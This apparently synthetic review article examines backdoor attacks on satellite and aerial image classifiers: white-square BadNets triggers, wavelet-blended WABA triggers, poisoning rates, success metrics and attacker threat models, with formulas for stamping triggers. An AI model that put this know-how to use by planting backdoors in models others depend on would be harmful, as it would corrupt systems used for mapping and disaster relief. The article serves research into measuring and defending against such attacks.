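# Backdoor attacks on satellite image classifiers: how vulnerable they are, what transfer learning changes, and which defences have been tested

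## How a backdoor gets into a satellite image classifier

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model during training so that it answers ordinary inputs correctly but gives an answer the attacker picked in advance when a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. For an image classifier, the trigger can be as plain as a small white square in one corner. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the attack in *BadNets*, using handwritten digits and traffic signs, and most later studies also used everyday images. Islam, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sub-Band Backdoor Attack in Remote Sensing Imagery* that researchers have paid much less attention to images from satellites and aircraft, although government agencies use them for disaster relief, urban planning and homeland security.

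Much of the work on satellite images concerns scene classification, which gives each image tile a single label, such as "river" or "highway". In *EuroSAT*, Helber, Bischke and colleagues (2017) used such a classifier to detect changes in land use and help improve maps. An attacker who could make the classifier label a tile containing a new factory as "forest" would hide the factory from any system that reads only the labels.

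### From pixels to a label

A tile reaches the classifier as a stack of number grids called bands. Each band records the light in one range of wavelengths. An ordinary photograph has three bands, for red, green and blue. The usual classifier is a convolutional neural network, which passes the stack through a series of layers. The early layers hold filters, small grids of weights that slide across the image and respond strongly wherever the pixels match a particular pattern. *Deep Learning from Space* (Brewer, 2022) describes the typical progression from edges in the first layer to simple shapes in the second and more complex features in deeper layers. The final layers turn these responses into one probability per class, and the most probable class becomes the label.

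Nobody writes the filters by hand. Training takes a set of tiles $x_i$ with known labels $z_i$ and looks for the weights $\Theta$ that make the total error small:

$$\min_\Theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x_i),\, z_i\big)$$

$F_\Theta(x_i)$ is the network's output for tile $x_i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a penalty that grows as the output departs from the label. The expression has no term for why a tile has its label, so training shifts the weights towards whatever pattern predicts "river", whether that is a winding band of water or a white square. The square is easier to learn because it looks identical every time.

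### What sets satellite images apart

Studies in this field repeatedly use two datasets. One is UC Merced, which Yang and Newsam (2011) released in *Spatial Pyramid Co-occurrence for Image Classification*. It has 100 tiles in each of 21 classes, including airplane, baseball diamond, river and storage tanks. Each tile measures 256 × 256 pixels in three colours, at one foot per pixel, so it covers an area about 78 metres across. Helber and colleagues note that the images were taken from an aircraft, so backdoor papers that call them satellite data are slightly imprecise. Brewer and colleagues used UC Merced in a study that Xu, Bai and colleagues (2022) describe, in *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing*, as the first exploration of backdoors in satellite image classifiers.

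Helber and colleagues built EuroSAT from images taken by the European Space Agency's Sentinel-2A satellite. The dataset has 27,000 tiles, each 64 × 64 pixels in 13 bands. At 10 metres per pixel, a tile covers 640 metres on a side. The tiles fall into 10 classes: annual crop, permanent crop, pasture, herbaceous vegetation, forest, river, sea or lake, highway, residential and industrial.

Both datasets contain overhead images, which Yang and Newsam say generally lack "an absolute reference frame". A parking lot seen from above is still a parking lot after a quarter turn, whereas a stop sign in an ordinary photograph has a top and a bottom. *Overhead MNIST* (2021) concludes that rotated copies make sensible extra training examples for overhead imagery, which they would not for handwritten digits. Rotation also moves a trigger that was stamped in a fixed position. If a team rotates its tiles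 by quarter turns after an attacker has stamped them, the square in the bottom right corner will appear in all four corners across the rotated copies.

*A systematic review of the use of Deep Learning in Satellite Imagery* (2022) reports that almost all satellite imagery has at least four bands, while many sensors record more than ten and some over a hundred. An attacker therefore has more places to put a trigger, and a person who looks only at the red, green and blue bands sees only part of the data. The pixels also have a known size on the ground, so a trigger has a physical size. A square five pixels wide is 50 metres across in EuroSAT and about 1.5 metres across in UC Merced. Sentinel-2 records its aerosol, water vapour and cirrus cloud bands at only 60 metres per pixel, so the sensor could not have captured a crisp 50-metre square in any of them.

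Labels are also scarce. Sentinel-2 delivers about 1.6 terabytes of compressed images a day, but someone has to label each tile, and Helber and colleagues blame the lack of reliable labels for slow progress in the field. UC Merced is so small that altering ten tiles per class changes a tenth of the data.

Finally, many classes resemble one another. In EuroSAT the closest pairs are annual and permanent crops, and residential and industrial buildings. UC Merced has separate classes for dense, medium and sparse housing, and Yang and Newsam argue that the arrangement of the elements often distinguishes such classes. Images within a single class can also vary greatly. Brewer shows one beach at 10 metres per pixel and another at 30 centimetres, and the two look very different.

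### Planting the backdoor

The basic attack, which later papers call the BadNets attack, needs a trigger and a target class, which is the label the attacker wants images with the trigger to receive. Islam and colleagues ran it on EuroSAT with a white square in the bottom right corner as the trigger and "River" as the target class. They stamped the square on 10% of the training tiles from each class, changed those tiles' labels to "River" and trained the network on them together with the untouched tiles. If the attack works, the network still classifies a highway tile as "Highway" but switches to "River" when the square is added.

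The stamping itself is one line of arithmetic, applied pixel by pixel:

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x'$ the stamped one and $\Delta$ the trigger pattern. The mask $m$ sets how far the pattern replaces the original at each pixel. For example, if a pixel has brightness 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the pattern is white ($\Delta = 1$), the pixel stays at 0.3 where $m = 0$ and becomes pure white where $m = 1$. With $m = 0.2$ it becomes 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.44, a faint overlay that an inspector might miss. Wang, Yao and colleagues give this general form of the formula in *Neural Cleanse*, with mask values anywhere between 0 and 1. Islam and colleagues used only mask values of 0 and 1 and applied the formula to each of the 13 bands in turn, though an attacker could stamp only some of them.

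Gu and colleagues suggest imagining a backdoored classifier as two networks side by side, one that classifies the image and one that detects the trigger, with a final step that lets the second override the first. The attacker usually cannot add a second network because the victim has fixed the design, so a single set of weights has to do both jobs. In their digit classifier, Gu and colleagues found that some first-layer filters had become dedicated trigger detectors. They found no such filters in their traffic-sign classifier, where the trigger appeared at many sizes and angles, but they did find groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only when the trigger was present.

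Islam and colleagues' attack is all-to-one, meaning that every stamped tile should receive the same label whatever it shows. In an all-to-all attack, stamped images from each class should receive the label of the next class. Gu and colleagues, for example, trained a network to classify a stamped 3 as a 4. On EuroSAT, with the classes in alphabetical order, a stamped forest would be labelled herbaceous vegetation and a stamped highway would be labelled industrial. An all-to-all attack looks harder to learn because the network still has to recognise what the image shows, while in an all-to-one attack it can ignore the rest of the image once the trigger is there. On digits the difference was small, and the all-to-all network gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of stamped images.

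People often confuse backdoors with adversarial examples, which are test images altered slightly to make an honestly trained model misclassify them. Xu and colleagues show one in which a barely visible disturbance changes the model's label from "Airplane" to "Runway". To make such an image, an attacker typically searches for the change that most increases the model's error within a limit on its size. Wang and colleagues distinguish the two by saying that an adversarial change works only on the image it was made for, whereas one trigger works on all images. This is a good rule of thumb, but researchers have also found universal perturbations that fool a model on many images. A firmer distinction is that a backdoor attacker must first gain access to the model or its training data, whereas an adversarial example alters only the test image and exploits an existing weakness.

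### Measuring the attack

Three numbers describe a backdoor attack: the poisoning rate, the clean accuracy and the attack success rate (ASR). Suppose an attacker alters 50 of the 1,000 tiles in a training set. The poisoning rate is then 5%. The test set has 200 tiles, 20 of which show rivers, the target class. Without the trigger, the network labels 190 of the 200 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 95%. When the attacker stamps the trigger on the 180 tiles that do not show rivers, the network labels 162 of them "River". The ASR is 162 out of 180, or 90%.

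The attacker also needs to keep clean accuracy high, because a victim who tests the network on untouched tiles will reject one that performs badly. In Gu and colleagues' digit experiments with a single target, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor. They also found that as the share of stamped images in the training set grew, the backdoor failed less often but the network made more mistakes on clean digits.

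Papers define the poisoning rate slightly differently. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, divide the number of poisoned images by the size of the whole training set, as the example does. Xu and colleagues describe the rate as poisoned images over benign ones, which taken literally gives 50 over 950, or 5.3%. Gu and colleagues added stamped copies to the training set and kept the originals, so 50 copies would make up 50 of 1,050 images, or 4.8%. The choice of definition matters little at 5%, but with 500 poisoned images the three calculations give 50%, 100% and 33%.

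Abbasi and colleagues' formula can inflate the ASR because it counts the whole test set, including images that already belong to the target class. In the example, if all 20 river tiles keep their label after stamping, the ASR rises only from 90% to 91%. In a dataset with two equally large classes, however, a perfectly accurate network with no backdoor would score 50%. Similar-looking classes also inflate the ASR, though less. If a clean network mistakes some medium-density housing for dense housing, those errors count as successes for an attack that targets "dense residential".

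### Borrowed networks

Few remote-sensing teams train a network from scratch, because they have too few labelled tiles. Instead they use transfer learning, which means adapting a pretrained network, one already trained on other data, to the new task. The usual starting point is a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. Helber and colleagues report that the features such networks learn carry over well to overhead images. A ResNet-50 (a common network design) pretrained on ImageNet reached 98.57% accuracy on EuroSAT's red, green and blue bands.

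The other ten bands are harder to use with pretrained models. *Mission Critical* (2024) notes that common software libraries assume three-channel images, which rules out their pretrained models for most satellite datasets. One alternative is to pretrain on satellite archives. *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025) trains networks on 1.2 million Sentinel-2 patches and evaluates them on EuroSAT, which has the same 13 bands.

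Brewer's review finds two common ways of adapting a pretrained network. Fine-tuning continues the training on the new tiles, which changes the pretrained weights. A team can fine-tune only the later layers, or it can fine-tune all of them with larger steps for the last few, as *Towards Better Exploiting Convolutional Neural Networks for Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2016) describes. Fixed feature extraction leaves the pretrained weights unchanged. The team runs each tile through the network, records the outputs of a late layer as a list of numbers and trains a new classifier on those lists. *Land Use Classification in Remote Sensing Images by Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) used this method, replacing a final layer of 1,000 outputs with a new one of 21, one for each UC Merced class.

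How a backdoor gets in depends heavily on which weights are still being trained. If the pretrained network's feature layers are frozen, a trigger in the new tiles can work only if those layers already respond to it in some way, and anything the network's publisher hid in them stays unchanged. Fine-tuning updates these layers, so they can learn to respond to a new trigger, and whatever the publisher hid may change.

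### Who is in a position to attack

An attacker with the least control only supplies data. Xu and colleagues consider this a realistic danger in remote sensing, where labelling is so laborious that researchers may use a third party's dataset as is. According to the survey *Backdoor Learning* (2020), this attacker can alter the dataset but cannot control the network, the training schedule or how the victim later uses the model. The victim does the training and can inspect and clean the data first.

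An attacker who trains the network for a client has far more freedom. Gu and colleagues formalise this case as one in which the client specifies the network's design, receives a set of weights and accepts them if accuracy on a private test set reaches a threshold. The attacker never sees the test set but may poison the training data, change the learning rate or set weights by hand. Islam and colleagues assume this kind of attacker, reasoning that small companies and local government agencies may lack the computing power to train networks themselves.

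The attacker can also publish a pretrained network and wait for others to build on it. The publisher does not know what the victim's classes will be, so Gu and colleagues require only that the trigger change the adapted network's prediction to any other class. They tested this by retraining a backdoored classifier of American traffic signs on Swedish ones. The attack relies on a common practice. In a survey of AI practitioners, *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) found that 48.1% fine-tuned third-party models, while only 24.3% said they used none.

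Whoever trains or publishes a network can also poison its training data, so all of these attackers can use an attack that needs only poisoned data. But someone who can only slip a few altered tiles into a public dataset may not be able to match a success rate that Islam and colleagues measured when they had full control over training.

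## Experiments with visible patch triggers on satellite images

Classifiers of satellite images can be just as vulnerable to a visible patch as classifiers of handwritten digits or photographs. In the most successful experiments, a white square of four pixels made the classifier assign the attacker's label to almost every tile, while clean accuracy hardly changed. Other experiments on overhead images failed for some classes, but so did some experiments on photographs. None of these studies attacked both kinds of image using the same protocol, so they cannot show whether satellite images are inherently easier or harder to attack.

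### Success rates from 0 to 100%

Brewer, Lin and Runfola (2022) reported the first experiments in *Susceptibility & defense of satellite image-trained convolutional networks to backdoor attacks*. According to Xu and colleagues, Brewer's team ran a BadNets-style attack on VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network, with a white square of 25 × 25 pixels as the trigger. They used UC Merced and a set of road images from Virginia, labelled by road surface quality. The square covers just under 1% of a UC Merced tile. On the ground it would measure about 7.6 metres on a side, roughly the footprint of a small house.

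Brewer and colleagues' attack success rates ranged from 0 to 100%. Their abstract reports a "strong dependence on the combination of classes targeted" and on features common in satellite images. Later papers don't always report the low results. Islam and colleagues, for instance, describe the team's attack success rate as high without mentioning the failures.

A range also doesn't show how well the typical attack works. UC Merced has 21 classes, so an attacker can choose from 420 combinations of source and target classes, and the road set adds six more. The abstract gives no average, and a range of 0 to 100% is consistent with either a single failure among hundreds of successes or an attack that usually fails.

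### Why the choice of classes could matter

Brewer's dissertation considers class similarity when discussing how well the attack worked, and the team later used similarity in a diagnostic for vulnerable models. Similarity plausibly matters, but it is harder to say whether it makes the attack more or less effective.

Consider a network that has already learned to respond to the square. A classifier computes a score $z$ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities, in such a way that the gap between two scores equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose the square raises the target's score by $\delta$ relative to the score of the true class. The target overtakes the true class when

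$$\delta > z_s - z_t = \ln\frac{p_s}{p_t}$$

where $p_s$ and $p_t$ are the probabilities that the network gives the true (source) class and the target class when the square is absent. If a tile of medium-density housing gets 0.55 for its own class and 0.40 for dense housing, the square has to add only 0.32. If a forest tile gets 0.99 for forest and 0.001 for runway, the square has to add 6.9, more than twenty times as much. On this account similar classes are easier to swap.

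During training, however, similarity between the classes could hinder the attack. A stamped tile of medium-density housing relabelled "dense residential" already looks a bit like dense housing, so the network can reduce its error by slightly shifting the boundary between the two classes, without using the square. A stamped forest tile relabelled "runway" differs from the tiles labelled "forest" only by the square, so the network has to use the square to tell them apart. Dissimilar classes might therefore make the network learn the trigger better, even though the trigger then has to overcome a larger difference between the classes. The abstract does not report which effect was stronger.

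The phrase "features common in satellite images" may refer to features that resemble the trigger. Seen from above, a white square 7.6 metres wide looks much like a pale roof. If clean tiles contain many such roofs, the network must learn to distinguish the trigger from them. The trigger's fixed position in the corner helps, but convolutional filters respond to a pattern wherever it appears, so the network has to work out the position in its later layers. This is one plausible reading, though some evidence discussed below counts against it.

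The choice of classes made almost no difference in attacks on digit classifiers. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another, using a single bright pixel as the trigger. The attack failed most often when turning a 1 into a 5, but still on only 0.09% of the stamped images. Some digits also resemble each other, so class similarity alone can't explain why some attacks on overhead images failed. Another factor must have contributed, and a likely one is the small number of tiles in UC Merced.

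### The lopsided road data

The road images raise a different problem, because two stretches of road with different labels might look identical from the air. To label the images, Brewer had thirty people drive 2,400 kilometres of Virginia roads with a phone app that measured vibration. The drivers' impressions of the road helped set the cut-offs for each phone and car. For one phone, an average vibration below 0.375 meant a high-quality road and anything above 0.600 meant a low-quality one, so stretches that measured 0.37 and 0.38 would get different labels.

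The classes also differ enormously in size. Of the 53,686 images, 47,557 show high-quality roads, 5,417 show middle-quality roads and only 712 show low-quality ones. If the backdoor experiment kept these proportions, then poisoning 10% of a class could mean two very different things:

- An attacker who stamps 10% of the low-quality roads and relabels them "high" alters 71 images, about 0.1% of the dataset.
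- An attacker who stamps 10% of the high-quality roads and relabels them "low" alters about 4,756 images. The "low" class would then hold more than six stamped images for every genuine one, and the network would learn "low" mainly as "has a white square".

The attack from high to low could succeed easily while the attack from low to high failed because there were too few examples. An analysis based only on class similarity would miss this difference, because the similarity between two classes is the same in both directions.

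The imbalance can also distort the ASR without any backdoor. A network that labelled every road "high" would be right 88.6% of the time on images in these proportions, and it would score a perfect ASR for any attack whose target is "high". Real networks are less extreme, but their ordinary errors would still inflate the ASR, as with UC Merced's housing classes. In Brewer's earlier study of road quality, classification reached 80.0% accuracy, and 99.4% of the predictions fell in the correct class or the one next to it. So about 19% of the images were assigned to a neighbouring class with no trigger present, while fewer than 1% were confused between "high" and "low". Running the same test images without the square would show how many already receive the target label.

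For that earlier study Brewer built a more even test set, with about half high-quality roads, a quarter middle and a quarter low. The choice of test set also affects how easily a victim can detect damage from a backdoor. If a backdoor destroyed the network's ability to recognise low-quality roads, clean accuracy would fall by at most 1.3 percentage points on a test set in the original proportions, and the victim might well accept the model. The drop could be 25 points on the more even test set.

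None of this applies to UC Merced, where all classes are the same size. But the abstract gives a single range of 0 to 100% for both datasets, so some or all of the extreme values may have come from the road data.

### A square that always worked

Islam and colleagues found no such variation. They ran the EuroSAT attack described earlier (10% poisoning, target "River") with squares from 2 × 2 to 10 × 10 pixels and trained a new network for each size. The designs included a small network with four convolutional layers, which they trained for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), and the much deeper ResNet-56.

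The ASR was 100% for all nine sizes on both networks. The small network had a clean accuracy of 93% without the backdoor and between 91% and 93% with it. ResNet-56 had 96% without it and 96% or 97% with it. Islam and colleagues report comparable results for a third design, EfficientNet. The smallest square covers about 0.1% of a EuroSAT tile, while Brewer and colleagues' square covers about 1% of a UC Merced image. The earlier attacks that failed therefore did not fail because the patch covered too little of the image.

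The result held for three more datasets, where every square from 2 × 2 to 10 × 10 again reached 100%. Sat-4 and Sat-6 consist of aerial images of the United States, each 28 × 28 pixels, with four bands and a resolution of one metre per pixel. So2Sat has patches of 32 × 32 pixels from the Sentinel satellites, and Islam and colleagues used ten bands and all 17 classes.

So2Sat is the most interesting of these because its classes are hard to tell apart. They include compact high-rise, compact mid-rise and compact low-rise buildings, and the clean network classified only 62% of the test images correctly. With the backdoor, it classified between 60% and 63% correctly and gave the attacker's label to every image stamped with the white square. Hard-to-separate classes therefore do not protect a model by themselves, at least when the attacker stamps images from every class.

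These results are limited evidence against a dependence on class combinations. On EuroSAT, the attack had to make the classifier label images from the nine other classes as "River". It must have worked for all nine, because the overall ASR would have dropped to about 89% if it had failed completely on even one. But "River" was the only target, so 81 of the 90 possible combinations of source and target class remain untested. "River" might be an easy target, although the same attack succeeded with the targets chosen for the other datasets.

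When every attack succeeds 100% of the time, the success rates can't show which networks or trigger sizes favour the attacker. Islam and colleagues write in their discussion that EfficientNet was more vulnerable to backdoors than the other designs, but those also reached 100%, so the success rates don't support that ranking. Finding any differences would require lowering the poisoning rate until the attack starts to fail.

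### What explains the difference

In *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022) mainly studied a less visible trigger, but they also tested Brewer and colleagues' white square for comparison. They used four networks and two datasets, UC Merced and AID, which has 10,000 Google Earth images in 30 classes. They poisoned 30% of the training images in an all-to-all attack, which turned a stamped image of a river into a "runway", for example.

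On AID the square achieved an ASR between 94% and 99.6%. On UC Merced it managed only about 45% on three of the networks and 86% on the fourth, AlexNet, which is the oldest and simplest of them. (The clean accuracy listed for AlexNet is also 86.29%, to the last digit, which might suggest a copying slip. But another patch attack also did best on AlexNet, so the high value is believable.)

If anything, these figures overstate how well the attack works, because Dräger and colleagues count any wrong label on a stamped image as a success, including ordinary mistakes. At an ASR of 45%, the classifier still labelled 55% of the stamped tiles correctly, even though almost a third of the training tiles had carried the trigger.

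Clean accuracy followed the same pattern. With the white square, it fell by 12 to 14 percentage points on UC Merced for the three networks that resisted the attack, but by less than two points for every network on AID. Resistance to the attack and the loss of clean accuracy probably have the same cause. If a network does not learn to use the square, a stamped river labelled "runway" is just a mislabelled river, and mislabelling 30% of the tiles will damage any classifier. Once the network learns to associate the square with "runway", the false labels no longer contradict the true ones and clean accuracy recovers.

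The two attacks differ in how many examples the network gets of each label change. In Dräger and colleagues' attack, each class has its own change, such as rivers to runways or runways to sparse housing, so the poisoned images are divided among as many changes as there are classes. In Islam and colleagues' attack, the network only has to learn to label any image with a square as a river.

| Experiment | Training images | Poisoning rate | Stamped images per change of label | ASR |
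|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dräger and colleagues, UC Merced | 1,050 | 30% | 15 | 45–86% |
| Dräger and colleagues, AID | 5,000 | 30% | about 50 | 94–99.6% |
| Islam and colleagues, EuroSAT | up to 27,000 | 10% | up to 2,700 | 100% |
| Islam and colleagues, So2Sat | 352,366 | 10% | about 35,000 | 100% |

The absolute number of stamped images fits the pattern much better than the poisoning rate, which can't explain it because the attacks with the higher rate did worse. This isn't proven, though, because the amount of training changes along with the number of images. Dräger and colleagues trained every network for 15 epochs in batches of 64 images, which gives about 255 weight updates on UC Merced and about 1,185 on AID. Counting repeats, a network on UC Merced was trained on 4,725 stamped images, while Islam and colleagues' small network, trained for 100 epochs, had up to 270,000. Perhaps 315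 stamped tiles would have been enough if the networks had trained for longer. Nobody has tested this, although it would take little computing.

The number of source classes matters mainly because it affects how many poisoned examples the attacker has. Gu and colleagues succeeded on the MNIST digit dataset with both single pairs of classes and the all-to-all attack, so both can work in principle. But MNIST has about 7,000 images of each digit, whereas an attacker who poisons 10% of one UC Merced class has only ten poisoned examples. Neither the abstract nor the later papers that describe Brewer and colleagues' experiment give its poisoning rate, so it is unclear how close they came to having so few.

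Control over training probably played a smaller part. Islam and colleagues assume an attacker who checks the ASR before delivering the model, and who can therefore train until the backdoor works and discard the runs in which it doesn't. This is an advantage, but the training they describe is ordinary training on poisoned data, and experiments on digits have produced almost the same success rates by poisoning the data alone.

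UC Merced is far sharper than EuroSAT, at 30 centimetres per pixel against 10 metres. But if sharper images resisted the attack, it should have been harder on Sat-4 and Sat-6, at one metre per pixel, and it was not. These two datasets also count against the idea that the network confuses the trigger with pale roofs. Sat-6 has a class for buildings, and the trigger squares would have measured between 2 and 10 metres on the ground, about the size of real roofs. However, Sat-6 also has 324,000 training images, and with that much data a network may learn distinctions that it could not learn from UC Merced. A proper test of the effect of resolution would coarsen the same tiles step by step and repeat the attack each time.

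The most likely explanation for the differences between the three studies is that a white square works reliably on overhead images when the network is trained on enough stamped examples, and that the choice of classes starts to matter when there are few. Pretrained starting weights may also have contributed. If this explanation is right, the small datasets common in remote sensing give some accidental protection against an attacker who can only alter a few tiles, but not enough to rely on.

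### Digits and photographs

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) has the closest set-up to Islam and colleagues' on ordinary images. Khan and Abusaqer stamped a white 3 × 3 square in the bottom right corner of images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They drew the poisoned images from every class except the target and relabelled them as the target. Images in both datasets are 28 × 28 pixels, the same size as those in Sat-4 and Sat-6, so the square covers the same share of the image.

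At a poisoning rate of 10%, the ASR was between 98.8% and 100%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.7 percentage points. At 5%, the lowest ASR was still 96.7%. Islam and colleagues report 100% for a 3 × 3 square on Sat-4 and Sat-6. The gap is too small to mean anything, especially since the classifiers were so different. Khan and Abusaqer used logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest, which are much simpler than convolutional networks. Logistic regression gives each pixel its own weight for each class, so it can learn the backdoor by giving large weights to nine pixels in the corner. The attack therefore hardly needs a deep network or any special property of satellite images.

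Results on photographs are less consistent. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, trained more than 11,000 backdoored networks on MNIST and two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 with 10 classes and TinyImageNet with 200. They varied the size, position and colour of a square patch, and the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 2%. In most cases they started from pretrained networks and froze nearly all the layers.

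Under these conditions, the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from about zero to more than 90%. For example, Abad and colleagues attacked ResNet-152, a very deep network, by poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10 with a black square in the bottom right corner. Widening the square from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised the ASR from 40% to over 90%. On TinyImageNet, a square in the middle worked well, but one in a corner usually had almost no effect. They suggest that this is because the objects in TinyImageNet are often off-centre. Contrast also mattered, because a black square in the corner of an MNIST image does little against the black background.

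The wide range that Brewer and colleagues found is not limited to overhead images. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020), which used CIFAR-10 and photographs of flowers, also concludes that success "varies widely" with the network's design and other factors. The effect of a given design also changes from one set-up to another. Abad and colleagues found AlexNet the hardest network to backdoor, while Dräger and colleagues found it the easiest on UC Merced. Abad and colleagues froze AlexNet's convolutional layers, which may explain the difference.

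The attack success rate was 100% on EuroSAT and 40% on CIFAR-10, but the EuroSAT attack used ten times the poisoning rate, put the trigger in 13 bands instead of three and assumed an attacker in charge of training. The difference therefore does not show that satellite classifiers are more vulnerable. A corner patch on TinyImageNet has no higher success rate than the 0% found for some classes of overhead images, so that result is not evidence that overhead images are safer.

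A fair comparison would not be difficult to set up. EuroSAT and CIFAR-10 both have ten classes. A team could take the same number of images from each, keep only EuroSAT's red, green and blue bands, resize all the images to the same dimensions and train the same network from scratch on each dataset. The team would then need to test several poisoning rates, including some low enough for the attack to fail, and report results separately for all 90 pairs of source and target class. If the attack succeeded at a lower poisoning rate on EuroSAT than on CIFAR-10, or if its success varied more between class pairs, that would be evidence that the difference comes from the satellite images themselves.

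## Experiments with triggers built for remote-sensing images

A white square on a tile is easy to see, so later attacks on satellite classifiers hide the trigger by spreading it thinly over the whole tile, putting it in spectral bands that people rarely look at, or matching it to the terrain. Most attacks with published figures have success rates between 70% and 100%. Only the attack that uses extra bands relies on data that ordinary photographs lack.

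### Hiding a trigger in the coarse part of the image

Dräger and colleagues call their main attack WABA, short for wavelet transform-based attack. A wavelet transform separates an image into a coarse version, which holds the broad areas of light and dark, and the fine details needed to restore the original. The attacker transforms both the tile $x$ and a trigger image $\tilde{x}$, blends the two coarse versions and leaves the tile's own details alone:

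$$x'_{app} = (1-\alpha)\,x_{app} + \alpha\,\tilde{x}_{app}$$

The subscript stands for "approximation", the usual name for the coarse part, and $\alpha$ sets the trigger's strength. The inverse transform then combines the blended coarse part with the tile's original details to produce the poisoned tile.

The simplest wavelet, the Haar wavelet, shows why this hides the trigger. It splits each block of 2 × 2 pixels into a coarse part, which is the block's average (up to a constant factor), and details, which record how each pixel differs from that average. Suppose a block of the tile has brightness values of 100 and 104 in the top row and 96 and 100 in the bottom row, on a scale from 0 to 255. The same block of the trigger is a strong checkerboard, with 180 and 60 above 60 and 180. The averages are 100 and 120, so with $\alpha = 0.2$ the blended average is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 120 = 104. The details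 come from the tile, so each of its pixels rises by 4 and the block becomes 104, 108, 100 and 104, with no trace of the checkerboard. Blending the pixels directly at the same strength would give 116, 95.2, 88.8 and 116, and the checkerboard would show through.

Dräger and colleagues used a smoother wavelet and applied the transform twice, so their coarse part averages over roughly 4 × 4 pixels, an area about 1.2 metres across on the ground in UC Merced images. Roof edges and tennis court lines stay sharp, and the trigger adds only a soft pattern.

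They built two trigger images for each dataset. The Mixup trigger is the average of ten images from ten different classes, and the Mixcut trigger joins strips cut from ten such images. Every poisoned tile in a dataset received the same trigger at a strength of $\alpha = 0.4$. As with their white square, they poisoned 30% of the training images in an all-to-all attack.

At that strength, where the trigger has a brightness of 120, a dark forest at 60 rises to 84 and a bright beach at 200 falls to 168. The tile loses contrast but keeps its sharp edges, as if photographed through thin haze. Someone comparing it with the original would probably notice the change, but someone who sees only the poisoned tile might attribute the low contrast to the weather or the camera.

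### How well the overlay works

Dräger and colleagues count any wrong label on a stamped image as a successful attack, so the table compares the share of wrong labels with and without the trigger for one network, ResNet-18.

| Trigger | UC Merced, without trigger | UC Merced, with trigger | AID, without trigger | AID, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 16.3% | 45.1% | 6.9% | 93.6% |
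| Warping (WaNet) | 17.3% | 21.3% | 23.2% | 23.9% |
| WABA, Mixup | 7.8% | 73.3% | 8.3% | 96.2% |
| WABA, Mixcut | 6.2% | 88.8% | 6.4% | 97.6% |

A clean ResNet-18 misclassifies 4.3% of images on UC Merced and 5.3% on AID, so WABA lowers clean accuracy by one to four percentage points.

By this comparison, WaNet, an attack that warps the image slightly instead of adding anything to it, hardly worked at all. On AID, the networks made at most two percentage points more mistakes with the trigger than without it, so nearly all of WaNet's apparent success was ordinary error, much of it probably caused by training on so many false labels. Dräger and colleagues found the altered images very hard to tell from the originals and concluded only that WaNet sacrifices performance for stealth.

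WABA works, and its success depends more on the dataset than on the network. When Dräger and colleagues tried the Mixup version on 16 networks, the ASR was between 67% and 93% on UC Merced and between 93% and 98.5% on AID. The white-square trigger also worked better on AID, which supplied more stamped images for each change of label.

But the number of stamped images can't be the whole explanation. On UC Merced, the white square and the Mixcut trigger each had 15 examples for each change of label, yet the square reached about 45% on three of the four networks, while Mixcut reached 88% or more on all four. A likely reason, which isn't specific to overhead images, is how the networks combine information from different parts of a tile. The three networks on which the square did poorly, including ResNet-18, average their final feature maps over all positions before choosing a label. For a tile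 of 256 × 256 pixels, these maps are 8 × 8, so a square in one corner strongly affects only a few of the 64 positions, and averaging dilutes its effect. An overlay affects all 64. AlexNet, on which the square reached 86%, does not average in this way and passes each position to its final layers separately. The same three networks learned the square on AID, so averaging doesn't prevent them from learning it, but it may mean that they need more examples or more training.

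The strength of the trigger also affects how much the false labels reduce clean accuracy. With $\alpha = 0.1$ on UC Merced, clean accuracy was about 92% when Dräger and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training images but only about 63% when they poisoned 40%. As with the white square, false labels do the most damage when the network fails to learn the trigger. A stronger trigger raised both the ASR and clean accuracy. A fainter overlay therefore gives the attacker a weaker backdoor and a model that the victim is more likely to reject.

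### What the wavelets contribute

The wavelet transform adds almost nothing to the success rate. Dräger and colleagues also blended the triggers directly into the tiles' pixels at the same strength and tested ResNet-18 on UC Merced. With the Mixup trigger, the ASR was 71.3% for direct blending and 73.3% for WABA. With Mixcut, it was 91.2% for direct blending and 88.8% for WABA. Clean accuracy differed by less than a percentage point in both cases.

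The case for the wavelet method therefore rests on its trigger being harder to see, and the evidence for that is thin. Dräger and colleagues show example images but give no numerical measure of how much a poisoned tile differs from the original, and they did not ask people to pick out the poisoned ones. In their examples, direct blending makes the tile look blurry, while WABA keeps the texture and changes only the overall look. This is consistent with the Haar block above, where the wavelet method changes each pixel by 4 and direct blending changes them by between 7 and 16. Dräger and colleagues could have reported average differences of this kind for every poisoned tile.

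They acknowledge that their two triggers differ in stealth. Mixcut had the higher success rates in scene classification, but the sharp joins between its strips leave a visible watermark of horizontal stripes. They recommend Mixup as the better compromise. Mixup, which they consider harder to see, had an ASR of 67–85% on UC Merced across the four networks they compared in detail, and the 88–92% figure is for Mixcut.

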